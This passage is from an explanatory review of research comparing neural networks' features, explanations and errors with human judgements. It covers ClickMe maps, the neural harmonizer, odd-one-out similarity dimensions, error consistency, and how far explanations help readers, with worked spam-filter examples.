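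The study also compared models and people at the class level, with each colleague as a class. The researchers used the choices that each model predicted to reconstruct the face it associated with each colleague, and did the same with people's actual choices. The network trained on frontal views came closest to the faces reconstructed from people's choices. All five networks had a lower average error against those faces than the pixel model did, but only the two reconstruction networks correlated with them better than the pixel model.

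These matches came from linear models that learned from each participant's ratings how to weight a network's activations. Attempts to get predictions from the networks without such fitting failed. The results therefore show that a network's activations contain the features people use, but not that the network relies on those features in its own task, which is what someone checking a classifier needs to know.

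### Important regions in ImageNet photographs

The human data on object recognition come mainly from two online games. In ClickMe, a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and these parts appear on a blank canvas until a network can name the object. In Clicktionary, a second person names it instead. Each game produces importance maps, which give the probability that a player marked each pixel. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs and Clicktionary only 200, but Clicktionary's maps are more reliable.

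*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) compared these maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each photograph and divided the average by 0.66, the agreement between two halves of the players. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38% of the agreement between players, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25.

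Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 generally agreed less with people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% agreement, the same as BagNet33, whose accuracy was only 63%. The Clicktionary maps showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and agreement. People tended to mark animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

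ClickMe players' marks cluster in the middle of the picture, so Fel and colleagues averaged all the players' maps and scored this single map on every photograph as a baseline. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than the baseline did.

The fall in agreement could also come partly from the explanation method, since some of the networks are transformers, whose gradient maps Bang and colleagues found to be blocky. The method can't be the only cause, because ConvNeXt is convolutional.

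Each of these figures is an average of scores for individual photographs from all classes. Grouping the scores by ImageNet class would be an easy first step towards class-level evidence.

### Training a network on the human maps

Fel and colleagues also tried to remove the trade-off. Their neural harmonizer adds a penalty to the usual training objective when a network's map differs from the human one:

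$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\sum_i\bigl\lVert z(P_i(g))^+-z(P_i(h))^+\bigr\rVert_2+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

$g$ is the network's gradient map and $h$ is the human map. $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several resolutions, so the two maps have to match in both broad regions and details. $z$ gives every map a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a network is not penalized if its scores are all ten times larger than the human scores. The plus sign keeps only the above-average parts. The last two terms are the ordinary classification error and a penalty on large weights $\theta_j$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the terms.

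After this training, a vision transformer's agreement with people on the validation photographs rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Agreement also improved for the other three networks trained this way, all convolutional.

The 72.6% alone is weak evidence that the transformer uses the features people use, because the training rewarded it for producing human-looking gradient maps and the test measured the same kind of map. A network could conceivably learn to produce such maps while still using the background. A better test would compare the network's behaviour with people's, without using heat maps from the network.

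### How much of an object is enough

Fel and colleagues tested how people and networks turn visible features into a decision. They took the 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of which showed animals, and made versions that revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels against a background of noise. Each of 199 online participants saw one version of each photograph for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds in all to press a key for "animal" or "not animal". The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted as "animal" if the top class was an animal.

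A decision curve plots accuracy against the share of important pixels shown. If people recognise most animals from 10% of the important pixels and a network needs 40%, the network's curve rises later. Because the time limit kept people from reaching perfect accuracy, the researchers rescaled the curves and compared how fast they rose.

The result again favoured a less accurate network. BagNet33 matched the human curve better than any other network trained in the usual way, and the more accurate ones tended to match it less well. An ordinary vision transformer turned the visible features into correct answers less efficiently than people did. The harmonised transformer came much closer to people, even though its training had included no human decisions. This closer match is better evidence than the transformer's maps that it had learned to use the same parts of the object as people do.

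The experiment is flawed as evidence of process agreement because it revealed pixels in order of their importance to people. Suppose people recognise a fox by its face and a network recognises it by its tail. When 10% of the pixels are visible, they show the face, so people answer correctly and the network fails. The network's curve rises later, even if it uses the tail to decide in exactly the same way that people use the face. Revealing each network's own most important pixels first would help to distinguish a difference in features from a difference in process.

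*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares three measures of agreement between networks and people, the ClickMe, Clicktionary and decision scores. The correlations between them were all higher when the harmonised networks were included. The paper interprets this as a sign that the harmonizer aligned the networks' visual strategies with people's. That may be right, but adding a few networks that score high on all three measures would raise the correlations anyway. For networks that have not been harmonised, agreement with people on maps is a less reliable guide to agreement on decisions.

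### Whether the trade-off holds for newer networks

The trade-off reappears in a larger set of image classifiers. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) analysed hundreds of networks, of which 111 were as accurate as people on a corrected version of ImageNet and four were more accurate. Agreement with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy, peaked at a Wide ResNet50 trained on images with small changes designed to fool it, and then fell steeply. A network of this kind captured about half the variance in the human maps. The more accurate networks relied more on background textures, watermarks and labels.

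The researchers also tested whether design choices predicted agreement. Training data and methods did among the less accurate networks, but no choice they tested, including the number of parameters and the use of a transformer, made a significant difference among the more accurate ones.

This extends the 2022 result but doesn't independently replicate it, because Linsley and Serre worked on both studies and both used the ClickMe maps and gradients. The 2025 study smoothed the gradients, and the best network changed from DenseNet121 to one trained to resist attacks. The 2022 study had already included 13 networks trained for robustness, so part of the change may come from the smoothing. The trade-off therefore seems to hold, at least when measured with gradients, for image classifiers up to about 2023, the date of the most accurate family in the set. The study did not test large multimodal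 models such as GPT-4o on these maps.

Networks that differ in accuracy usually differ in design and training data too, which makes it hard to know what causes the disagreement. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the design, size and data the same and varied only the training objective. They used a type of classifier that also estimates how probable an image is. For an image $x$ and label $y$,

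$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

The first term on the right rewards correct labels, and the second rewards a good model of what images look like. The training objective scales the two terms so that they influence the network equally, then weights them by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The network learns only to classify when $\alpha=0$ and only what images look like when $\alpha=1$.

Of eleven settings, 0.3 gave the best match with the ClickMe maps. The network's maps were scattered over the picture at zero, concentrated on the parts that people mark at 0.3, and spread out again at higher values. A classifier may therefore agree less with people partly because its training rewards any cue that predicts the label, including a patch of texture.

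An intermediate setting was also best on the other five benchmarks, which included judgements of gloss and the choice between shape and texture. If each of the eleven settings were equally likely to be best, the best would still avoid both ends on all six benchmarks about 30% of the time, and $\alpha=1$ was unlikely to be best anyway because a network with that setting has never learned to classify. Stronger evidence is that four of the six optima lay around 0.5 or 0.6. The setting that best reproduced people's uncertainty about ambiguous images was 0.8, far from the 0.3 for features. This suggests that a network can be uncertain where people are and still use different evidence, although those networks had trained on different images.

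Matching people's outputs can conflict with accuracy, partly for mathematical reasons. Researchers often measure whether a network and people make mistakes on the same images, corrected for chance. If people are right on 80% of the images and a network on 98%, the score can't exceed about 0.15, even if people misclassify every image the network does. With equal accuracies, it could reach 1. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out this conflict in a standard benchmark. It also reports that blurring the test images makes networks' errors and their preference for shape over texture much more like people's. Blurring doesn't change the trained network, so part of the measured disagreement depends on how much fine detail the network receives.

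### Dimensions behind similarity judgements

A heat map can show that a network uses a dog's head, but not whether the network treats the head as part of an animal or as a brown, furry patch. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* by asking which properties make two objects seem alike.

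People gave 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects from a set of 1,854 and picks the one least like the others. The researchers simulated 20 million answers for the network VGG-16, using 24,102 photographs of the same objects. For each pair of photographs in a set of three, they multiplied the network's activations number by number and added up the products to get a similarity score. They counted the photograph outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

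They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would reproduce the answers, using no negative values and mostly zeros. The simplified example below has only two dimensions, "food" and "red and round".

| Object | Person: food | Person: red and round | Network: food | Network: red and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cherry | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Banana | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
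| Red ball | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given a tomato, a banana and a red ball, the person pairs the tomato with the banana (similarity 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4) and rejects the ball, while the network pairs the tomato with the ball and rejects the banana. Given a tomato, a cherry and a hammer, both reject the hammer. The tomato and cherry have a similarity of 4.25 for both the person and the network, but 94% of it comes from "food" for the person and from "red and round" for the network.

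The real data gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, sorted them into semantic, visual, mixed and unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or what it is for. More of VGG-16's dimensions were visual or mixed, and four other networks also leaned towards visual properties. The researchers removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each answer. In many cases, as with the tomato and cherry, people and VGG-16 gave the same answer for different reasons.

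The overall correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, which does not reveal this difference. Even dimensions with the same name could differ. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but some animals scored low on it while cages and mesh scored high. Heat maps and synthesised images had both supported the names people gave to the network's dimensions, and only comparing those dimensions with the human ones revealed the mismatch.

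The evidence covers a collection of objects, so it is more general than a heat map but doesn't explain how a classifier assigns any one label. People may also judge similarity by different properties from those they use to recognise objects. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely mainly on visual properties when they recognise objects quickly. The distinction between visual and semantic properties is also not always clear. For example, the human dimensions listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated".

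### Similarity judgements by language and multimodal models

Training on language seems to reduce the visual bias. Mahner and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns to link pictures with text, still had this bias, but less of it than VGG-16.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from a language model and a multimodal model. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), these were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now old. The answers gave 66 dimensions that people could interpret, and objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. The dimensions also matched patterns of activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities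 with people's but aren't identical.

Models trained only on text can be weak on visual properties, whereas image classifiers can have the opposite weakness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used language models' representations to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions fell short of the noise ceiling of 67.67% (guessing gives 33%), and the models diverged from people on properties that depend on seeing the object. The people had judged pictures, so some of the gap may come from visual details that a word doesn't convey.

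These results concern what the models associate with objects, and the models could have learned some of those associations from people's descriptions. A multimodal model may group zebras with horses as people do and still label a photograph "zebra" because of the grass in it.

### Words in language inference

Prasad and colleagues' study of natural language inference is the closest counterpart for text. They compared people's written reasons with eight models, ranging from a bag of words, which ignores word order, to the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used Integrated Gradients to find the words that were important to each model's predictions, then measured in three ways how well those words agreed with the written reasons.

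The base version of BERT agreed most with people on all three measures, although it was not the most accurate model. Accuracy did not predict agreement, and the large versions tended to agree with people less than the base versions did. As with the photographs, the scores are averages over individual examples. Separate averages for "follows", "contradicts" and "neither" would be closer to a class-level result.

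The ranking may partly reflect how well Integrated Gradients works on each model, since in Bastings and colleagues' tests it found planted words less reliably in BERT than in an LSTM. If the method makes more mistakes on one model, that model will seem to agree less with people than another that uses the same words. Planting a cue in each of the eight models would show how much this affects the ranking. For current language models, researchers could avoid gradients by deleting one word at a time and recording how the probability of the label changes.

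### Where the studies agree and where they clash

The studies agree that a model can get the right answers without using the evidence people use. VGG-16 picks the same odd one out as people, but for different reasons. ConvNeXt names more objects correctly than BagNet33 but matches the human maps no better. AlexNet may be another example, but its template is too doubtful to be strong evidence.

These studies also consistently show that training has a large effect on which features a network uses. VGG-Face and VGG-16 have the same architecture but very different templates. The five networks that learned from generated faces also shared an architecture but differed in how well they predicted people's responses. The neural harmonizer and the mixed training objective changed a network's maps without changing its architecture.

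The face studies differ on which training makes a network more like people, but their results can both be true because they compared different kinds of training. Song and colleagues compared identifying faces with sorting objects, and they credit practice in identifying individuals. Daube and colleagues compared identifying faces with reconstructing them, and found that the networks trained on reconstruction predicted people's ratings better. Using reverse correlation to test a network trained to reconstruct faces on male and female faces would help settle the question.

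Findings conflict more sharply on whether better models are becoming less like people. In the ClickMe studies, agreement with people falls once accuracy passes a certain point, and Prasad and colleagues found lower agreement in larger versions of the same language models. But the harmonised transformer improved on both accuracy and agreement, so greater accuracy doesn't have to reduce agreement. The similarity studies suggest that models are becoming more like people, since CLIP is less visually biased than VGG-16 and multimodal models group objects much as people do. However, the click maps record which parts of a photograph support a label, while the odd-one-out task records which objects belong together. A model could improve on the second and get worse on the first, and none of these studies measured both on the same multimodal model.

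## Deciding what a match or a mismatch shows

A match between a model's explanation and the human account shows different things depending on whether the explanation is faithful to the model. For a spam filter's word list, there are four cases, because the list may or may not match the human account and may or may not be faithful.

| | The list matches the human account | The list differs from the human account |
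|---|---|---|
| The list is faithful | The filter uses the same features as people on the messages explained | The filter uses other features, or the human account is wrong |
| The list is unfaithful | Nothing follows about the filter, although it looks safe | Nothing follows about the filter, although it looks faulty |

Neither a high nor a low overlap score can show which row applies. Kares and colleagues mention an existing criticism of this kind for images, that if a heat map misses the object, either the map or the classifier may be at fault.

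### From shared features to a shared way of deciding

Even a faithful match doesn't show that the model reasons as people do. Suppose a person and a spam filter both base their decisions on whether a message asks for a password and whether its sender is unknown. The person calls a message spam only if both are true, while the filter labels it spam if either is true.

| Message | Number | Person | Filter |
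|---|---|---|---|
| Password request, unknown sender | 480 | Spam | Spam |
| Password request, known sender | 20 | Not spam | Spam |
| No password request, unknown sender | 20 | Not spam | Spam |
| No password request, known sender | 480 | Not spam | Not spam |

The person's rule and the filter's rule agree on 96% of the messages. When a message has both features, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5 under either rule, because the feature added second raises the score from 0 to 1 under the person's rule and the feature added first does so under the filter's. The values also average 0.5 and 0.5 over all the messages that each rule classifies as spam, so the two class-level explanations are identical. Only the 40 messages with a single feature show the difference between the rules, and one of these might be a genuine request from an employer's IT department.

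Schyns and colleagues distinguish three degrees of equivalence between people and deep networks: the same responses (output agreement), the same stimulus features behind those responses (feature agreement), and the same algorithm applied to those features (process agreement). Researchers mostly test only the responses. Schyns and colleagues regard the same algorithm as the ultimate goal, but they want evidence about features first. This makes sense because if people use "prize" and a filter uses the archive stamp, they have no shared evidence whose processing could be compared.

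The University of Glasgow's *Researchers propose a roadmap to understand whether AI models and the human brain process things the same way* (2022) quotes one of the researchers, who wants models to use the same process as people "so we don't just have the illusion that the system is working". A psychologist who wants a model of human vision needs this, but most users of a spam filter would probably settle for one that relies on sensible features and handles the 40 unusual messages correctly, whatever its algorithm.

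### A good score from the wrong mechanism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that good predictions of human responses are poor evidence of a shared mechanism. They borrow Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way.

Dujmović and colleagues' main evidence concerns representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare networks with brains. Researchers record how a network and a brain respond to the same images, measure how much the responses differ for each pair of images, and correlate the two sets of differences. The team trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position indicated the object's class. For some choices of position, this network matched recordings from monkeys' visual cortex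 as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

For example, suppose a monkey's responses to cars and fruit differ by 2, those to fruit and animals by 3, and those to cars and animals by 5. A researcher puts the patch in column 0 for cars, column 2 for fruit and column 5 for animals. A network that responds only to the patch's column will show the same differences. They will correlate perfectly with the monkey's, although the network has learned nothing about cars, fruit or animals.

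A word list names the features, so it is less prone to this problem than measures that compare only the relations between classes, such as odd-one-out similarities or patterns of confusion.

Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments, which change one property of the images and compare the results across conditions. They object that Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain responses and behaviour, averages over such conditions. One study whose data it uses tested both photographs and line drawings to find out how much networks rely on shape, but a score averaged over both doesn't show this.

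Better measures of internal similarity might help, but researchers don't agree on which to use. Grujičić argues that different measures identify different mechanisms as the shared one, with no way to decide between them. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose comparing models with brains using the strictest set of mappings that still works between individual animals. A very strict mapping would fail even between two brains of the same species, while a very flexible one can make almost any two systems look alike. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) similarly requires a model to match both behaviour and internal processing about as well as individuals match each other. This extends the noise ceiling from answers to mechanisms, but it needs recordings from inside the brain, which few people who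 want to check a classifier will have.

### The replies to Bowers and colleagues

The article drew many published commentaries, which Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues quote and answer in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*. Several commentators thought the article had told psychologists to abandon deep networks. Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence that future networks couldn't overcome at least some of the failures. Bowers and colleagues reply that they had recommended further work on such networks, alongside other kinds of model.

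Love and Mok dismiss many findings from laboratory experiments as "cognitive science trivia" and argue that models built to explain them rarely apply to anything else. Wichmann and colleagues want both prediction and explanation, because they don't trust an explanation that predicts nothing. Bowers and colleagues reply that controlled experiments also test predictions, and help show why a prediction succeeds.

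Love and Mok also cite a causal test by Sexton and Love, which replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a transformed version of a brain's response to the same picture. The network still recognised objects more often than chance. Bowers and colleagues point out that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They add that the transformation might have turned the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture, in which case the test would not show that the brain and the network represent objects alike.

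Bowers and colleagues seem to have the better argument when they say that a high score does not establish a shared mechanism. The replies they quote mostly defend deep networks as a research tool, which is a separate question from whether a particular classifier decides as people do. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge a few successes in controlled experiments, such as networks that reproduce human illusions of gloss.

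### Matches that come from selection

Researchers can also produce a match by choosing among explanations. Suppose a model doesn't decide as people do, but each of five explanation methods has a 20% chance of giving a list that looks human. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one gives such a list is $1-0.8^5=0.67$. A researcher who reports only the most human-looking list would then find a match in about two out of three such models.

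Bowers and colleagues think the field encourages this. They describe reviewers and editors who wouldn't accept evidence that networks aren't human-like unless the paper also offered a way to make them more so. One commentator, Tarr, urged researchers to worry less about what current models can't do. This evidence is largely anecdotal, but researchers can remedy the problem with little effort by reporting the lists from every method they tried.

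### Different answers from similar abilities

A mismatch can also mislead. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently know that objects fall but lack the motor control to show it. Firestone suggests three ways to keep such limitations from distorting a comparison.

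Researchers can give the model human limitations. A tiny change to a photograph can make a network misclassify a cat as a dog, and people typically don't notice the change. Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still make them misclassify the photographs. People who saw the altered cats only briefly also labelled them as dogs.

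Researchers can also give people the same constraints as the model. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its fixed labels, so it may call a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from such labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* analyses these data differently and questions how much the agreement shows, but still finds it above chance.

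A fair comparison sometimes requires different versions of the task for people and networks. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed fundamentally different because their accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but researchers had chosen those patches for people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches for the network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way. Fel and colleagues' decision curves have the same weakness as the original comparison.

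Some differences remain after such adjustments. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted set of labels can explain this, since the networks chose between the same two answers as people. Bowers and colleagues report that other networks have succeeded at such judgements, but only when the test images resembled the training images.

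Firestone's argument is about what networks are capable of, so it offers limited reassurance about a particular classifier. Most of the networks he discusses label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", because they rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't predict the class, and these networks relied on shape instead. Firestone concludes that networks can use shape if their training requires it. But a company that has deployed one of the original networks still has a classifier that relies on texture. His rules are most useful for finding mismatches that the test created, for example by giving people and the model different sets of labels.

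### Telling a harmless mismatch from a fault

Suppose a researcher has confirmed that a fraud filter relies on the word "kindly", which no annotator mentioned. This mismatch has three likely explanations. The word may be a valid sign of fraud that people overlook. It may be a spurious cue from the training archive. Or it may influence people without their knowing it, in which case their account of how they decide is wrong. Two tests help to distinguish these explanations.

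| Explanation | Does "kindly" predict fraud in mail from other sources? | Do people's labels change when "please" replaces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid cue that people miss | Yes | No |
| Spurious cue | No | No |
| Incomplete human account | Yes or no | Yes |

The explanation alone can't settle what a match or a mismatch shows. Chen and colleagues prove a related result about single predictions. Without assumptions about what people already know of the task, an explanation can help them understand the model's decisions, but it can't help them understand the task or recognise the model's errors. For example, a reader who knows nothing about fraud can't tell from a word list whether the model is wrong to rely on "kindly".

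The other sources have to be independent of the training data. New mail from the same archive would have the same quirks, just as the test photographs of horses carried the same photographer's tag as the training photographs.

Whether people can see a cue doesn't settle whether it is valid. Malhotra and colleagues added single pixels to photographs so that the pixels correlated with the class. Networks learned to classify by the pixels instead of the objects, even when people could hardly see the pixels. A faint trace of disease on an X-ray might be just as hard to see. The trace should still predict the disease at another hospital, while an artefact of the first hospital's equipment shouldn't.

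The human account can be wrong because researchers asked for too little. Firestone imagines two people looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one of whom says "man" and the other "marble". They probably see the same thing, and each might have given the other's answer second. Asking for several labels or reasons would reveal this. Researchers can also score machines against an inflated picture of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", a term it takes from Buckner. For example, radiologists may say they judge only the tissue, when a hospital's name on the film also affects their diagnoses. Showing them the same films with and without the name would test this.

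Relying on a valid cue can also do harm. Suppose "kindly" occurs in 40% of frauds and 2% of honest messages, but in 20% of the honest messages from one group of English speakers. The word predicts fraud well overall, but relying on it would put that group's honest messages under suspicion ten times as often as honest messages in general. Fraudsters could also stop using the word once they learned that it raised suspicion. Before treating a mismatch as harmless, a researcher should therefore check whom the errors affect and how easily someone could fake or remove the cue.

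### An unexpected rule in a network of users

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a mismatch that seemed to reveal a fault. The paper explains graph neural networks, which classify items by their own properties and those of the items they are connected to. Its method picks typical members of each class. For each one, a language model writes and refines a rule that separates that member and the items closest to it in the network's internal representation from other items.

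In one dataset, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the rule for "inactive" described users whose connections were also inactive. Although this looked like a mistake, the rules for this dataset agreed with the network on 92% of test items. Armgaan and colleagues inspected the neighbours of inactive users and found that the network had labelled many of these neighbours inactive too. They conclude that the network had wrongly learned that inactive users are connected to each other, and that the rule had exposed this shortcut.

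They may be right, but the rule may also reflect how they built it. The language model's input included the network's labels for neighbouring users. Graph networks of this type mix information between neighbours, so neighbours tend to get the same label whatever cue the network relies on. A rule based on neighbours' labels could therefore have high fidelity without describing what causes the network's decisions. Changing a user's connections and recording whether the label changes would be a better test.

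### Editing one cue or setting two against each other

An explanation becomes a testable prediction when a researcher specifies in advance which edit should change the label. If a spam filter and people both rely on the word "prize", replacing the prize offer with a meeting request should change both sets of labels. The filter and the people must label the same edited messages, and the people must not have seen the originals, or they might remember their earlier answers.

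When two cues usually occur together, editing one may not be enough. A researcher can then test messages with every combination of the two. Here are invented results for prize offers and the archive stamp, with 200 messages of each type.

| Message | People who say "spam" (%) | Filter's "spam" labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize offer with stamp | 95 | 98 |
| Prize offer without stamp | 94 | 12 |
| Ordinary message with stamp | 4 | 90 |
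| Ordinary message without stamp | 3 | 2 |

People and the filter almost agree on the first and last rows, which resemble the training data. The middle rows show that people and the filter use different cues. On average, a prize offer raises the share of "spam" answers by 91 percentage points for people and 9 for the filter, while the stamp raises it by 1 point for people and 87 for the filter. The same design would distinguish the two rules about passwords and unknown senders, because it includes messages with only one of the two features.

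The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People generally called a cat with elephant skin a cat, while most networks trained on ImageNet called it an elephant. Researchers summarise such results as shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers by shape}}{\text{answers by shape}+\text{answers by texture}}.$$

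If people answer by shape for 90 of 100 pictures, by texture for 5 and with something else for 5, their shape bias is 90/95, or 0.95. A network that answers by shape for 20, by texture for 60 and with something else for 20 has a shape bias of 20/80, or 0.25. A network that answers by shape for 5, by texture for 15 and with something else for 80 also scores 0.25, although it failed to recognise either object in most of the pictures. A report of shape bias should therefore include the share of other answers, as a check on whether the pictures were too strange for the network.

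Later work suggests that the preference for texture isn't fixed. Firestone reports that Hermann and colleagues also produced a shape bias by adding blur and colour distortions to the training images. The 2026 study of low-pass filtering found that blurring the test images has a similar effect. Anyone who reports a shape bias therefore has to specify how the network was trained and how sharp the test images were.

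### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Cue-conflict tests require a suspect. Error consistency doesn't, because it measures whether a model and people get the same inputs right and wrong. Two accurate systems will agree on many inputs by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected if their errors were independent. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, this is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

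and with $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the observed agreement, error consistency is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a model is right on 90% of images and a person on 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they are both right or both wrong on 80% of the images, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.23. Among 100 images, both are right on 75, only the model on 15, only the person on 5, and neither on 5, compared with the 2 that both would get wrong by chance.

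An agreement of 80% is thus much less impressive than it sounds. It is also uncertain if it comes from only 100 images, since the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about −0.07 to 0.53, compared with about 0.14 to 0.33 for 1,000 images. The highest possible kappa for these two accuracies is 0.62, because in every 100 images the model is right on at least 10 that the person gets wrong. It makes sense to compare the measured kappa with this maximum and with the kappa between two people.

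Bowers and colleagues report that error consistency between people and a range of networks was close to zero when Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced this measure to the field in 2020. It improved for networks such as CLIP that were trained on much larger datasets. But the ten networks then at the top of Brain-Score still reached only 0.17 on pictures reduced to their edges. These figures predate current multimodal models, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

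Error consistency ignores which wrong label each side gives. If a person mistakes a wolf for a husky and the model mistakes it for a sofa, that counts as agreement. The measure also can't show why an error occurred. A low kappa is a good reason to look for differences in the features the two sides use, starting with the images that only one side gets wrong.

### What readers take from an explanation

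All this assumes that readers understand the explanation correctly. One test is to ask them to predict what the model will do. Kares and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that such tests gave mixed results. In HIVE, a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw Grad-CAM heat maps predicted better than chance. Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the output of only one of the three classifiers they tested.

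HIVE also found that a heat map's overlap with the object in the photograph didn't indicate how well people could judge whether a prediction was correct. Overlap is a common measure of agreement with people, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation will help anyone spot a mistake. Colin and colleagues also found no association between measures of fidelity and how well people could predict the model's decisions.

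Making an explanation easy to understand can create new problems. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements, some of which followed from the explanation and some of which went beyond it. For example, an explanation might give the smallest change to an application that would get a loan approved, but that doesn't mean the feature to be changed is the most important one.

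Participants understood lists of feature importance and plots of the model's decisions best, but they also drew the most unfounded conclusions from them. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation. The models were transparent and the explanations were faithful to them, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the mistakes. A class's word list is much like a list of feature importance, so a reader might well assume that the filter ignores every word not on it.

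People's preference for an explanation is a poor measure of its success. Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between a written rule and a diagram of the same explanation, five times each. They chose the rule in 200 of 300 cases, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the diagram, but they were not asked to predict a label from either version. In the GloVE study, participants rated one set of rules as more useful than another but predicted the judge's labels hardly any better with it.

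### How much an explanation could help a decision

Before running a user study, a researcher can calculate how much the best possible reader could gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information for a decision and distinguish three values:

- the theoretical value is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information;
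- the human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people don't already achieve without the explanation;
- the behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they receive it.

In the medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. With data from hospital records and chest X-rays, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score the doctor could get without looking at any patient's data, so an explanation could have helped. LIME and SHAP explanations alone, without the X-ray, provided much less than this, and less than showing a similar patient did.

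Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the input and the prediction doesn't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no information. It can still help people, who don't extract everything from an input such as an X-ray, but its designer has to say what information they miss.

Class-level explanations inform people about the model rather than about one patient, so the proof doesn't carry over to them directly. Someone deciding whether to use a spam filter can't learn from a single message whether the filter relies on the archive stamp. The same arithmetic can still show how much a comparison with people can help. Suppose 60% of filters are sound. Using a sound filter scores 1, using a flawed one scores 0, and rejecting any filter scores 0.5. Without further information, the best choice is to use the filter, which gives an expected score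 of 0.60. Someone who always knew which filters were sound would have an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, so no explanation can add more than 0.20.

Suppose the filter's explanation matches the human account for 90% of sound filters and 30% of flawed ones. Using the filter after a match and rejecting it after a mismatch gives an expected score of 0.54 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.71, a gain of 0.11. If reviewers are reluctant to reject filters and still use half of those with a mismatch, the expected score falls to 0.655, which halves the gain. If the explanation is unfaithful and matches for 80% of both sound and flawed filters, it adds nothing, because the chance that the filter is sound remains 60% after either result.
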